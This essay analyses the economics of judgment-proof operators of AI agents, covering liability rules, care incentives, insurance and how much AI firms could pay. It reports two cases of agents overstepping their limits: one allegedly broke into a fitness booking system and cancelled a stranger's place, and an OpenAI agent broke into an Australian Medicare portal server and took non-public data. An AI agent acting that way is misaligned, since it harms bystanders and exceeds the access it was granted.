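# Judgment-proof operators and the incentive to deploy risky AI agents

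## What is a judgment-proof operator of AI agents?

A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full the damages a court could order. The term comes from the economics of accident law. A firm that can lose no more than it owns has little financial reason to prevent losses larger than that.

Suppose a company with two founders and $2 million in assets runs AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The agents handle invoices for small businesses by logging in to accounts, writing to suppliers, correcting records and sending payments. A fault in them could do $10 million of damage to people who have never dealt with the company, such as suppliers whose records the agents overwrite or strangers whose accounts they debit. Even if the courts found the company liable for all of it, the victims would recover at most $2 million between them and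 bear at least $8 million of the loss themselves.

The company is judgment-proof for that accident, but not for one that costs $1.5 million. If an accident cost $100 million, it could pay only 2% of the cost. Being judgment-proof is therefore a matter of degree, and a firm doesn't have to be poor to be judgment-proof. According to an essay in Lawfare, the judgment-proof problem is one of three reasons why frontier AI firms, which build the most capable models, spend too little on safety. The two-founder company is a clearer case because it is thinly capitalised, meaning that its assets are small relative to the harm its activity could cause.

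### Who can do harm to whom

Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) describes a shift from models that produce content to agents that navigate the internet and carry out complex tasks. An agent's wrong action can hurt bystanders, whereas a wrong answer mostly hurts the person who relied on it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a man in Australia who wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full. He asked his agent for help, and it allegedly broke into the booking system and cancelled someone else's place to make room for him.

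Four parties matter in a case like the invoicing company's. The developer trains the model the agent runs on. The operator, here the two-founder company, deploys the agent and sets its task and permissions. The customer pays the operator for the result, and the victim bears the harm. One party can hold several of these roles. The man who wanted the fitness class was both the operator and the only customer. Other parties may also be involved, such as a cloud company that hosts the model or a firm that adapts it. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, calls this the "many hands" problem in an interview with Douglas in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* How the law will divide liability among these parties is unsettled.

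A business that hires the invoicing company can ask whether it carries insurance and, if it doesn't, demand a lower price or go elsewhere. A stranger whose account the company's agent debits has no such chance and must rely mostly on liability law for protection.

### What liability is for

Liability compensates victims by moving the loss to whoever caused it. It also deters accidents, because a firm that expects to pay for them has a reason to avoid them. A shortage of assets weakens both effects. If a company with $2 million in assets causes $10 million in harm, the victims recover only a fifth of their loss, and the founders, who expected to lose at most $2 million, had less reason to prevent the accident. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, apply this reasoning, which the economist Steven Shavell modelled in 1986, to start-ups that sell legal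 advice from AI. Such companies can serve thousands of users cheaply, and one systematic error could cause damage many times greater than their assets.

Deterrence affects two decisions a firm makes, how much care to take and how much of the risky activity to do. Care is spending or effort that makes an accident less likely or less severe when the activity goes ahead. The invoicing company takes care when it requires a person to approve every payment above $1,000, or tests its agents on dummy accounts. It sets its activity level when it decides whether to offer the service and whether to run fifty agents or five thousand. The two decisions are separate because a firm can take reasonable care with each agent and still run far too many of them.

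What a firm owes also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were. Lior, who favours this rule for AI, compares it to the rule for tiger owners, under which even a careful owner pays if the animal gets out and bites someone. Under negligence, whoever causes the harm pays only if they took less care than the law requires, so the victims of a careful operator bear their own losses, even if the operator is rich.

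Victims can collect only $2 million because of limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. The founders' houses and savings are therefore out of reach. Abolishing the rule would reduce the problem but not end it. If each founder had $1 million of personal wealth, the victims would still be $6 million short.

### Other ways of not paying

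Firms also escape payment for reasons unrelated to their assets, and these require different remedies. For example, a firm may never be identified. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that an injurer who sometimes escapes detection pays, on average, a fraction of the harm, while a judgment-proof injurer pays for all of the harm up to a cap.

If victims trace harm to a rich company one time in five, it pays $2 million on average for a $10 million accident. The two-founder company, whose victims always find it, also pays $2 million, because that is all it has. A daily limit on payments that halved the damage to $5 million would cut the rich company's average payment to $1 million, so it has a reason to install the limit. The two-founder company would save nothing, because it would still lose its whole $2 million. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan find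 that the two kinds of injurer take the same precautions only when precautions affect the chance of an accident but not its size, and paying for them does not use up assets that victims could claim. Larger awards can make up for the times an injurer escapes liability, but they can't recover more than $2 million from a firm that has only $2 million.

The operator of an AI agent may be harder to identify than the party responsible for most other hazards. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that AI systems have no bodies and can copy, split and merge, and that a "single" agent is often an ensemble of instances running on several models. A victim may know that an agent emptied an account but never learn who operated the agent.

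A firm may also be identifiable and have ample money but not be legally liable. It may have taken the care that negligence law requires, or the victim may be unable to prove what caused the loss. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, notes that AI produces outcomes its developers and deployers cannot fully anticipate, which is a problem for any rule that depends on what a defendant should have foreseen. Sometimes a statute caps liability, as the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 originally did at $350 million for an onshore facility. Such a cap gives a solvent company much the same incentives as a company that owns only that amount. Legislators can remove the cap by changing the statute, but that would not solve the problem of a firm that lacks the money to pay.

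Operators can also use contracts to limit their liability. Amir and colleagues report that many sellers of AI legal services put broad waivers of liability in their terms of service and label the product "legal information" or "self-help". These waivers can defeat a customer's claim regardless of the seller's assets. They generally do not bind third parties, who never agreed to them, so an operator's lack of assets matters more, and its terms of service less, when the harm is to third parties.

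These failures can hide one another. Suppose the invoicing company's $10 million of damage consists of 2,000 losses of $5,000 each. Few people will hire a lawyer over $5,000, so unless the victims can sue together, perhaps 200 of them sue and win. The company then owes $1 million and pays it, so its inability to cover the full $10 million never becomes apparent. A law requiring it to hold $10 million would not have compensated the other 1,800 victims.

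### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an agent run by OpenAI broke into an Australian government server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on its server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, wrote a small test file and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached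 patient records or deleted anything.

The victim, Services Australia, runs the portal and had no say in whether the agent ran. It learned of the breach from an email that OpenAI sent on 10 September. In *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, Stone (2026) counts 84 days between the first access and that email, including 54 before OpenAI noticed. Officials then had to establish what had happened, with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. Stone asked how much staff time this had taken and what other work had been delayed, but nobody could say. That would make any claim for damages difficult, since a court needs a figure.

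Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor and the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported in November that it was unclear whether OpenAI had broken any Australian law. Part of the difficulty, the lawyer Blaine Hattie explained in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), is that an agent has no legal personality and so cannot hold intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company that deployed it had them. A company that has committed no crime may still owe compensation.

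OpenAI's ability to pay was not in doubt. The AI researcher Toby Walsh complained instead to the *Guardian* that such companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026).

If the two-founder company had been in OpenAI's place, with the same agent and the same way in, the actual damage might not have led to a very different result. If the clean-up cost a few hundred thousand dollars, the company's $2 million would cover it. But if the agent did something worse, such as corrupting records that thousands of clinics rely on, and the bill passed $2 million, the government could win in court and collect only part of its loss. A fine would not help, because it would be one more claim on the same $2 million.

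Delay would also do more harm, because a small company can spend its cash or close in 84 days. OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of past agent runs, and a company of two people might never do such a review. The standards that Albanese announced in November, backed by financial penalties, would apply to frontier AI companies but, as he described them, not to a small operator that rents its model.

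### Why agents sharpen an old problem

Firms without much money have always been able to cause more harm than they can pay for. But many older hazardous trades require expensive equipment, such as lorries or ships, which victims can sometimes seize. An operator of AI agents needs only a computer and access to a model. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own machine and became popular with software developers in late January 2026. It can read email, deploy code and execute commands. By March, more than 260,000 users of GitHub, a site for sharing software, had bookmarked it. Anyone who installs such a program and gives it a task is an operator, however few assets they have.

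The number of agents also matters. A firm with 5,000 clerks needs a large payroll, and probably the revenue and reserves to support it. An operator can start 5,000 agents without a payroll, and the agents may all share one fault. If that fault costs strangers $2,000 per agent, the total loss is $10 million.

The harm an AI agent can cause depends mostly on what it can access, not on how much capital its operator has. An agent with authority over accounts that hold $10 million can lose $10 million, whether its operator is a bank or two people in a rented office. As operators grant agents wider permissions, the possible harm grows, even if the operators' assets do not.

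How often large losses will follow is uncertain. The fitness-class episode and the Medicare breach were both relatively cheap accidents, and neither shows an agent doing $10 million of damage. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, thinks that a very small minority of bad or careless actors could "wreak havoc" even if the vast majority of agents behave well. Besides the company's $2 million, founders could lose their reputations and the business's future profits, which gives them some reason to take care. That reason is probably weakest for an operator who can close one company and start the same agents under another.

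## How does limited ability to pay change safety spending and the decision to deploy?

Before deploying their agents, the founders of the invoicing company must decide how much to spend on safety and whether to offer the service at all. Summers (1983), in *Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, worked out how limited assets affect spending on safety. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, credits Summers with that result and extends the analysis to the decision to engage in an activity and to the purchase of insurance.

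### The basic model

Let *x* be what the operator spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, *H* the harm an accident does, and *y* the operator's assets. More care makes an accident less likely, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Society bears both the cost of care and the harm, whoever ends up paying, so it does best when the operator chooses the *x* that minimises

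*x* + *p*(*x*)*H*

which is the cost of care plus the average cost of accidents. Economists call that level of care efficient. Under strict liability, an operator with at least *H* in assets pays for all the harm and so minimises the same sum. An operator with less than *H* can lose only *y*. If it is risk-neutral, meaning that it looks only at average gains and losses, it minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*y*

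Suppose a fault in the invoicing company's agents would cost strangers $10 million, and the chance of this in a given year is 10% if the company spends nothing on care. Suppose also that spending *x* on care reduces the chance to *p*(*x*) = 0.10 · exp(−*x*/$100,000), so every $69,315 spent halves it. These figures are invented for illustration.

The efficient amount to spend on care is $230,259, which cuts the chance of an accident to 1% and the average harm to $100,000 a year. The total social cost is then $330,259. The last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of average harm, so spending more would be wasteful.

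With $2 million in assets, the company stops spending on care at $69,315, which leaves a 5% chance of an accident. Another dollar of care would prevent five dollars of expected harm but save the company only one dollar in expected payments. The social cost, counting both care and expected harm, is $569,315. The company spends $160,944 less than the efficient amount, which raises expected harm by $400,000.

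A company with $1 million or less spends nothing on care. If it has $500,000, for example, the first dollar of care reduces its expected payments by only 50 cents. A real company would probably still do some testing, because faults that hurt strangers often annoy customers too, but it would have little reason to add precautions that protect only strangers.

More generally, under strict liability, an operator with sufficiently low assets takes no care, and above that level its care rises with its assets (Shavell's Proposition 1). This doesn't require recklessness or misinformation, so the founders can choose $69,315 even when they know the risk exactly.

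### Deploying when the harm outweighs the benefit

The same arithmetic applies to the decision to deploy. Shavell shows that a risk-neutral operator goes ahead whenever its benefit exceeds *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*, although it should do so only if the benefit exceeds *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

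The company with $2 million spends $69,315 on care and expects to pay $100,000 in damages, which is 5% of $2 million, so it offers the service for any benefit above $169,315. If the service would earn $300,000 a year before these costs, the founders gain $130,685 on average. Strangers bear an average of $400,000 in uncompensated losses, so the service does more harm than good, leaving aside any gain to customers. A company with $10 million in assets would not offer it, since its own costs would be $330,259.

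If the service earned $400,000, it would be worth having only from an operator that took efficient care. With $69,315 of care, it would still cost society more than it earned. Making the operator more careful would then be a better remedy than keeping it out of the market, which would deprive society of a useful service.

Limited ability to pay can also affect how many agents a company deploys. Suppose the shared fault that costs strangers $2,000 per agent has a 5% chance of occurring each year. With 1,000 agents, the possible harm is $2 million, which is everything the company has. Each additional agent adds $100 a year to the average harm but nothing to what the company expects to pay. Liability therefore gives the company no reason to stop at 1,000 agents rather than 5,000.

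### Why negligence does better

Under a negligence rule that requires efficient care, the company owes damages only if it spends less than $230,259 on care. It compares that amount with the lowest total of care and expected damages it could face by spending less. For the company with $2 million, that total is $169,315, so it spends only $69,315 on care, just as it does under strict liability. For a company with $4 million, the total would be $238,629, so it complies with the rule because due care costs less.

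Under a negligence rule, operators with few assets are negligent, but they begin to take efficient care while their assets are still below the harm they could cause (the second half of Shavell's Proposition 1). In the example with $10 million of harm, the switch comes at assets of about $3.68 million, the harm divided by *e* (2.718). Under strict liability, an operator doesn't reach efficient care until it has the full $10 million. Shavell explains that negligence gives a stronger incentive because an operator that meets the standard owes nothing, whereas under strict liability more care only lowers the chance of having to pay.

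For companies of four sizes, the results are as follows.

| Assets | Care, strict liability | Chance of accident, strict liability | Deploys for a benefit above, strict liability | Care, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $0 |
| $2m | $69,315 | 5% | $169,315 | $69,315 |
| $4m | $138,629 | 2.5% | $238,629 | $230,259 |
| $10m | $230,259 | 1% | $330,259 | $230,259 |

Under a negligence rule, a company that takes due care pays for none of the harm that still occurs, so it deploys for any benefit above $230,259, even though its service costs society $330,259. This is true of rich companies too. For an operator with $10 million or more, strict liability leads to the right choices on both care and deployment, while negligence leads to the right choice only on care.

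The negligence rule achieves nothing extra below $3.68 million in assets, and many small operators would presumably fall there. In *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability*, Ganuza and Gomez (2004) propose demanding less care from operators with few assets. If courts required just under $169,315 of care from the company with $2 million, complying would cost it slightly less than being careless. The company would more than double its spending, the chance of an accident would fall from 5% to about 1.8%, and the social cost from $569,315 to about $353,000. Ganuza and Gomez concede that the rule fails where injurers can choose how many assets to hold, because it rewards them for holding fewer. Founders can usually decide how much money to leave in a company, so the proposal looks better suited to individuals than to firms that run agents.

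### When courts cannot define due care

The case for negligence depends on courts being able to define due care. For the invoicing company, due care might mean having a person approve every payment above $1,000, or above $100, or having a second model check the first. The standard for agents is largely unsettled, and Herbosch's point about unforeseeable outcomes suggests it may stay that way for some time.

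A small error in the legal standard can cause a large drop in safety spending. Suppose a court sets the standard at $250,000, about 9% too high. Carelessness would cost the company with $4 million a total of $238,629, which is less than the cost of complying, so it would cut its safety spending from $230,259 to $138,629. The company with $10 million would comply and spend $250,000, slightly more than is efficient, because carelessness would cost it a total of $330,259.

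Unpredictable verdicts have a similar effect. If the standard is right but courts mistakenly hold a careful company liable in more than about one case in five, the company with $4 million stops complying and goes back to spending $138,629 on safety.

A standard that is too low does the most damage because it also weakens the incentives of rich operators. If courts accepted $50,000 as due care, the company with $10 million would spend $50,000 instead of $230,259, and the chance of an accident would rise from 1% to about 6%. Even the company with $2 million would spend less than it does under strict liability. A rule that requires victims to prove carelessness, when they seldom can, would have much the same effect.

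In *Insolvency and Biased Standards*, Stremitzer and Tabbach (2009) study operators that may be insolvent when courts may set the wrong standard of care. They favour proportional liability, under which damages equal the harm multiplied by the probability that the operator's negligence caused it. Suppose an accident causes $10 million in harm and due care costs $230,259. If the company spends only $200,000, the chance of an accident is 1.35% instead of 1%. About a quarter of accidents are then due to the shortfall, so the company owes $2.6 million rather than $10 million. A company with $4 million can pay that, so it still gains by moving closer to the standard. Stremitzer and Tabbach find that this rule does better than other existing negligence rules, and better than strict liability, provided the standard is not too low.

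Proportional liability, however, would require courts to estimate how likely the accident would have been with proper care, which for a new kind of agent may be harder than deciding what proper care is. Strict liability requires neither judgement. Where courts can't make these judgements reliably, its simplicity may outweigh the advantage that negligence has for operators with assets between $3.68 million and $10 million.

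### Why the operator will not buy insurance

A company that cannot pay $10 million in damages may well be able to pay an insurance premium. If it took efficient care, the chance of an accident would be 1%, and a fair premium for $10 million of cover, equal to the expected payout, would be $100,000. The company would then spend $330,259 a year on care and insurance, nearly double its costs of $169,315 without insurance. Most of the benefit would go to strangers, because 80 cents of each premium dollar would cover harm that the company would never have paid for.

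Shavell's Remark 2 is that a risk-neutral party whose possible liability exceeds its assets buys no insurance, even at a fair price. A risk-averse party, one that would pay extra to avoid a gamble, buys none if its assets are below a critical level and full cover if they are above it. That level depends on how much the party dislikes risk. Suppose an owner's satisfaction with wealth grows as its square root, a common way to represent moderate risk aversion, and the chance of losing $10 million is fixed at 5%. The critical level is then about $5.1 million, so an owner with $4 million would still go uninsured, despite standing to lose everything.

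In Proposition 2, the operator can influence the risk by taking care. Under strict liability, if insurers can observe that care and price it, a risk-averse operator above the critical level buys full cover and takes efficient care. If they can't, the critical level is higher, and risk-averse operators above it buy only partial cover and generally don't take efficient care. This moral hazard will matter a good deal for AI agents if insurers can't see how they run from day to day. Risk-neutral operators buy no insurance in either case.

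In Shavell's model, even risk-averse operators buy no liability insurance under a negligence rule, because taking due care avoids liability and costs less than insuring their own carelessness. He notes that they might buy some if they were unsure how a court would judge their care. Better-capitalised operators of AI agents could therefore buy some insurance if the standard of due care is uncertain. Customers may also insist that operators insure, but they have more reason to insist on cover for their own losses than for those of strangers.

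None of this gives the company with $2 million a reason to insure voluntarily. Shavell therefore considers requiring such operators to buy insurance. For the same reason, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) also examines requiring them to hold a minimum level of assets.

### Care that victims partly pay for

Shavell assumes for convenience that taking care does not reduce the assets available to pay damages. That fits precautions such as paying attention while driving, but it fits AI agents less well because most of an operator's precautions cost money, such as engineers' time, test runs and staff to approve payments. Beard's *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990) shows that when care costs money, an injurer who might go bankrupt may take too little care or too much.

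If an accident bankrupts the company, victims cannot collect the money it has already spent on care, so they bear part of the cost of that care. *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) puts the effective price of a dollar of care at 1 − *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at care level *x*. If that chance is 40%, a dollar of care costs the company only 60 cents on average. A subsidy that large could outweigh the company's indifference to harm that exceeds its assets.

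In the invoicing example, the subsidy is tiny. At a 5% chance of an accident, the company gets a discount of about five cents on each dollar of care, while it ignores four fifths of the harm. By Miceli and Segerson's formula, its spending rises from $69,315 to about $70,770. It would take too much care only if its assets were between about $10.13 million and $10.23 million, and it would then overspend by less than $1,000. The discount shrinks as accidents become rarer, so Beard's effect does little to increase care against rare disasters. It might matter for an operator whose agents frequently cause accidents large enough to bankrupt it, but such an operator would probably not last long.

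It is less clear whether paying for care in money changes the ranking of the two legal rules. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that it does, with strict liability leading to more care than negligence because the two rules give the injurer different chances of having to pay. Miceli and Segerson find that negligence still leads to efficient care over a wider range of assets. On their formula, the invoicing company would start to take efficient care with assets of about $3.81 million under negligence and settle on it at about $10.23 million under strict liability, which is close to Shavell's result. With accidents this rare, the source of the money barely affects the company's costs, so Shavell's ranking seems the safer guide if courts set the standard correctly.

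Miceli and Segerson also include the cost of going to court. Suppose a lawsuit would cost the company $300,000 and the victims $200,000, and the company's lawyers get paid first. If the company has $500,000 or less, victims gain nothing by suing, so it takes no care under either rule. A company with $540,000 would spend $40,000 on care to bring itself down to that level, since this is cheaper than a 10% chance of losing everything. Paying the founders a $40,000 dividend would protect the company from lawsuits just as well and let them keep the money.

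### Preventing accidents but not limiting them

Many of the measures that make agents safer limit the damage from an accident rather than make one less likely. An operator can cap daily payments, keep backups, narrow permissions or install a switch that stops every agent at once. *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) shows that when care affects only the size of the harm, an injurer takes either efficient care or none. A measure that leaves the harm above the injurer's assets saves the injurer nothing. For example, a daily payment limit that halves the damage doesn't reduce what an operator pays if the remaining damage still exceeds its assets. An injurer will pay to limit the damage only if doing so brings the harm far enough below its assets to justify the cost.

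A companion paper, *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004), finds that injurers overspend only on measures that make accidents less likely. One cause is Beard's subsidy. The other is that an injurer may skip measures that limit the damage and spend more on prevention instead, which can happen even when accidents are rare and care does not reduce the injurer's assets.

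Suppose the company with $2 million could install a system that reverses mistaken payments. The system costs $40,000 a year and limits the harm from an accident to $1.5 million. With it, efficient spending on prevention falls to $40,547, and the total social cost, including the system, is $180,547. Because the company could pay $1.5 million in damages, it would bear the whole $180,547 itself. Without the system, its own costs are $169,315, so it leaves the system out, which saves it $11,232 and raises the cost to society by $388,768.

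Because it left the system out, the company spends $69,315 on prevention, $28,768 more than it would need to spend with the system. Its testing budget would make it look unusually careful. Testing budgets may therefore be a poor guide for regulators, insurers or customers who want to know how safe an operator is. They would learn more by asking how much damage the operator's agents could do before someone stopped them.

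### What an operator's future is worth

In all these versions of the model, the operator can lose only the assets it has today. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, objects in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that a bankrupt firm's owners also lose its future profits, whether the firm closes or its creditors take it over. His intuition is that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

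To include this objection in the example, suppose the owners of the company with $1 million in assets also expect future profits worth $3 million today, and would lose all of them after an accident. They now have $4 million at stake, so the company spends $138,629 on care, compared with nothing in the basic model. The chance of an accident falls from 10% to 2.5%, and the social cost falls from $1 million to $388,629. The company also deploys only if the benefit exceeds $238,629, up from $100,000.

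This is a big improvement, and it costs the government nothing. If the future profits were worth $9 million, the company would take the efficient level of care, and if they were worth more, it would take too much. Trout cites a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which fear of a ruinous accident can push care above the efficient level.

The prospect of future profits can make an operator more careful, but this helps victims only by making an accident less likely. If an accident happens anyway, the company goes out of business and never earns those profits. Victims still recover $1 million of their $10 million in losses, the same as they would without the $3 million in future profits.

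The wish to survive can also work against safety. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, a firm whose main worry is poor profits takes even less care than the basic model predicts, because spending on safety makes it more likely to fail from poor profits. A start-up with three months of cash left might see $138,629 of testing as a threat to its survival. Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, found that among roughly 350 US firms that went bankrupt, the rate of water pollution above permitted limits rose by 50% as bankruptcy approached. The prospect of bankruptcy may therefore make an operator less careful well before its assets run out.

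How limited ability to pay affects safety spending and deployment depends on whether an operator expects future profits that an accident would destroy. The largest AI companies do. Trout reports that investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, about 75 times its last annual revenue, which makes sense only if they expected much larger profits later. He concludes that for the major developers, being judgment-proof matters less than other problems, such as the race for market share.

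That race complicates the objection, because if the largest profits go to whoever deploys first, a valuable future is also a reason to deploy early. A start-up's founders may reason that they will have no future profits to protect unless they launch quickly. Trout also notes that Evans and Gilpatric assume profits cluster around a single likely outcome, whereas a new product may either succeed or fail. In that case, care need not rise steadily with a firm's assets.

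Among smaller operators, an established software firm with loyal subscribers and a good reputation has much to lose if its agents steal from strangers. A company that exists for one contract has almost nothing to lose beyond its current assets. Someone who runs an open-source agent from home may have no business to lose, but they don't have limited liability either, so they could lose their savings and perhaps their house.

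For future profits to encourage more care, the founders must also lose them if the company fails. Suppose the founders of the company with $1 million could start again under a new name and keep $2 million of their $3 million in expected profits. An accident would then cost them $2 million (the company's $1 million plus $1 million in lost profits), and they would again spend $69,315 on care.

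## Which operators of AI agents could not pay for the harm they might cause?

Operators of AI agents range from Microsoft to a student with a laptop, and estimates of the harm they might cause also vary widely. The memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* uses an ordinary software failure as a benchmark. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike hit about 8.5 million Windows computers, and the analytics firm CyberCube put the insured losses at up to $1.5 billion. At the high end, Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and warns that someone might use AI to deploy an even more destructive virus.

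No company could pay $16 trillion, so every operator is judgment-proof for some conceivable accident. A more useful question is which operators could survive an accident that is very large but still within the range of ordinary commerce.

### A $20 billion liability

In mid-2025 Trout asked whether the companies that build the most capable models could absorb an unexpected liability of $20 billion. Trout estimates that this is about the most liability insurance any company can buy; it is not a forecast of harm. The largest liability policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, cover a few billion dollars each, though some companies hold several. The companies that build the models also operate agents themselves, as OpenAI did in the Medicare portal breach.

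Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft easily exceed the $20 billion threshold for net assets. In July 2025, each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and a stock market value in the low trillions. Their net assets would have to have fallen by at least four fifths since then to drop below the threshold.

Trout thought it "very plausible" that the same $20 billion bill would bankrupt many of the start-ups, but this no longer holds for the largest of them. When Trout wrote, Anthropic had revenue of about $2 billion a year and investors valued it at about $60 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, more than enough to pay the bill. It then raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November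 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

By Tully's count, Anthropic has also signed $630 billion in contracts to buy computing capacity, 70% of which it can't cancel. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives somewhat different totals of $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in commitments. While the company is in business, these commitments are ordinary future costs that it expects to meet from revenue. If it went bankrupt, the suppliers would become creditors alongside the victims.

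Suppose an accident cost $200 billion, Anthropic had $200 billion left, and its suppliers had valid claims for the $441 billion in commitments it can't cancel. Creditors without collateral generally share what remains in proportion to their claims, so each would get about 31 cents on the dollar and the victims would recover $62 billion. The suppliers' claims would probably be smaller, since they could rent the capacity to someone else, but Anthropic could still fall well short of paying for the accident.

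OpenAI could probably pay $20 billion too, but it might need its investors' help. Its revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that this figure had not grown in two months and that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's projections. A $20 billion liability would equal almost five months of revenue at that rate, and the full amount that OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise in the autumn. That funding round was still open in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026). Investors who think the company is worth $1.25 trillion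 would have a strong reason to put in $20 billion to save it, as long as they still thought so after the accident.

Trout thought xAI was better able to pay for harm than its revenue of about $100 million a year suggested, partly because Elon Musk, the world's richest man, backed it. Musk would not have been liable for xAI's debts, so this depended on his willingness to pay them. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, which raised $75 billion in a public share sale in June 2026, so xAI's ability to pay now depends less on Musk.

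Trout's conclusion almost certainly still holds for smaller developers. In 2025 Mistral had annual revenue of about $30 million and Cohere about $100 million. Even if Cohere's revenue had since grown tenfold, $20 billion in damages would equal 20 years of revenue. Trout expected the start-ups to end up "very judgment-proof or not at all", and that seems to be happening.

### Why a high valuation is little help to victims

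A company valued at $1.25 trillion may have far less than that available to pay for harm it causes. A valuation takes the price investors paid for a small share of the company and scales it up to the whole, so most of that money never reaches the company. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a deal that brought in less than 1% of the valuation. The rest is shareholders' wealth, which victims cannot reach because of limited liability.

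A company has to sell new shares to turn its valuation into compensation, and investors might pay less for them after an accident. Share prices can fall sharply even without one. On Anthropic's first day of trading, its shares reached $114.99, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion, but fell to about $95 by mid-afternoon. In a few hours, the company lost roughly $350 billion in market value, more than all the cash it had. Trout writes that OpenAI's investors might respond to a sudden liability by putting in more money, or by collecting what collateral they had and trying to sell their shares, and that a rush to do so could force the company into bankruptcy.

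Most of an AI start-up's other assets are hard to sell. Its algorithms, trained models and brand are intangible, and Trout points out that such assets often sell for little when a firm defaults. A frontier model might be worth billions to a company with the engineers, customers and computers to use it, but creditors would be selling it just after it had caused a disaster, perhaps while regulators were deciding whether anyone could run it. Its value would also fall during the litigation as newer models came out.

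The engineers are worth even less to victims, because a company doesn't own its staff. California, where many of them work, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. In November 2023 more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. If an AI company went bankrupt, the employees who accounted for most of its value could leave before creditors took over.

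Computers are better for creditors, who can seize and resell them. Trout estimated that the 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus supercomputer were worth about $4 billion, assuming xAI owned them. Anthropic has mostly rented its computers, and spent only $482 million on capital equipment in the first half of 2026. Tully reports that Anthropic has now started to buy chips for some data centres, which would give victims more to claim unless it pledges the chips to lenders.

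### Small firms and individuals

A $20 billion test is of little use for firms that build on other companies' models, because few of them could do that much damage. An operator's ability to pay depends on how the possible harm compares with its assets. $20 billion is about a tenth of the cash Anthropic held in the summer and the money it raised in November combined, while a $10 million accident is five times everything the two-founder invoicing company owns.

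Many small operators, such as the legal-advice start-ups that Amir and colleagues describe, are probably closer in financial means to the invoicing company than to Anthropic. The mandatory-insurance memo predicts that the immediate deployer will have little capital in many realistic cases, and that victims' lawyers will seek compensation from the model's developer. Whether the developer would owe the victims anything is a separate legal question.

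Not every small firm is judgment-proof. A company with $2 million may be able to cover any harm its agents are likely to do if they only draft letters that a person reads before sending. Identifying judgment-proof operators therefore requires checking what their agents are permitted to do as well as how much money the operators have.

Individuals can now run capable agents on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. Limited liability doesn't protect these people's savings and houses, but other laws often do, at least in the United States. Gilles (2006) argues in *The Judgment-Proof Society* that most Americans are judgment-proof for larger claims because state and federal laws protect most of their income and property from creditors. The main protections cover homes, retirement funds, trusts and income, and bankruptcy can cancel much of the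 remaining debt. Someone with a valuable house and a good pension may have only $20,000 that a victim could collect. Gilles would count that person as 80% judgment-proof for $100,000 of harm and 98% for $1 million.

Gilles argues that claims below about $5,000 are often not worth bringing, because a plaintiff's lawyer in the US typically takes only a third of the award. A person with $15,000 in collectable assets would therefore face liability in proportion to the harm only for claims between $5,000 and $15,000.

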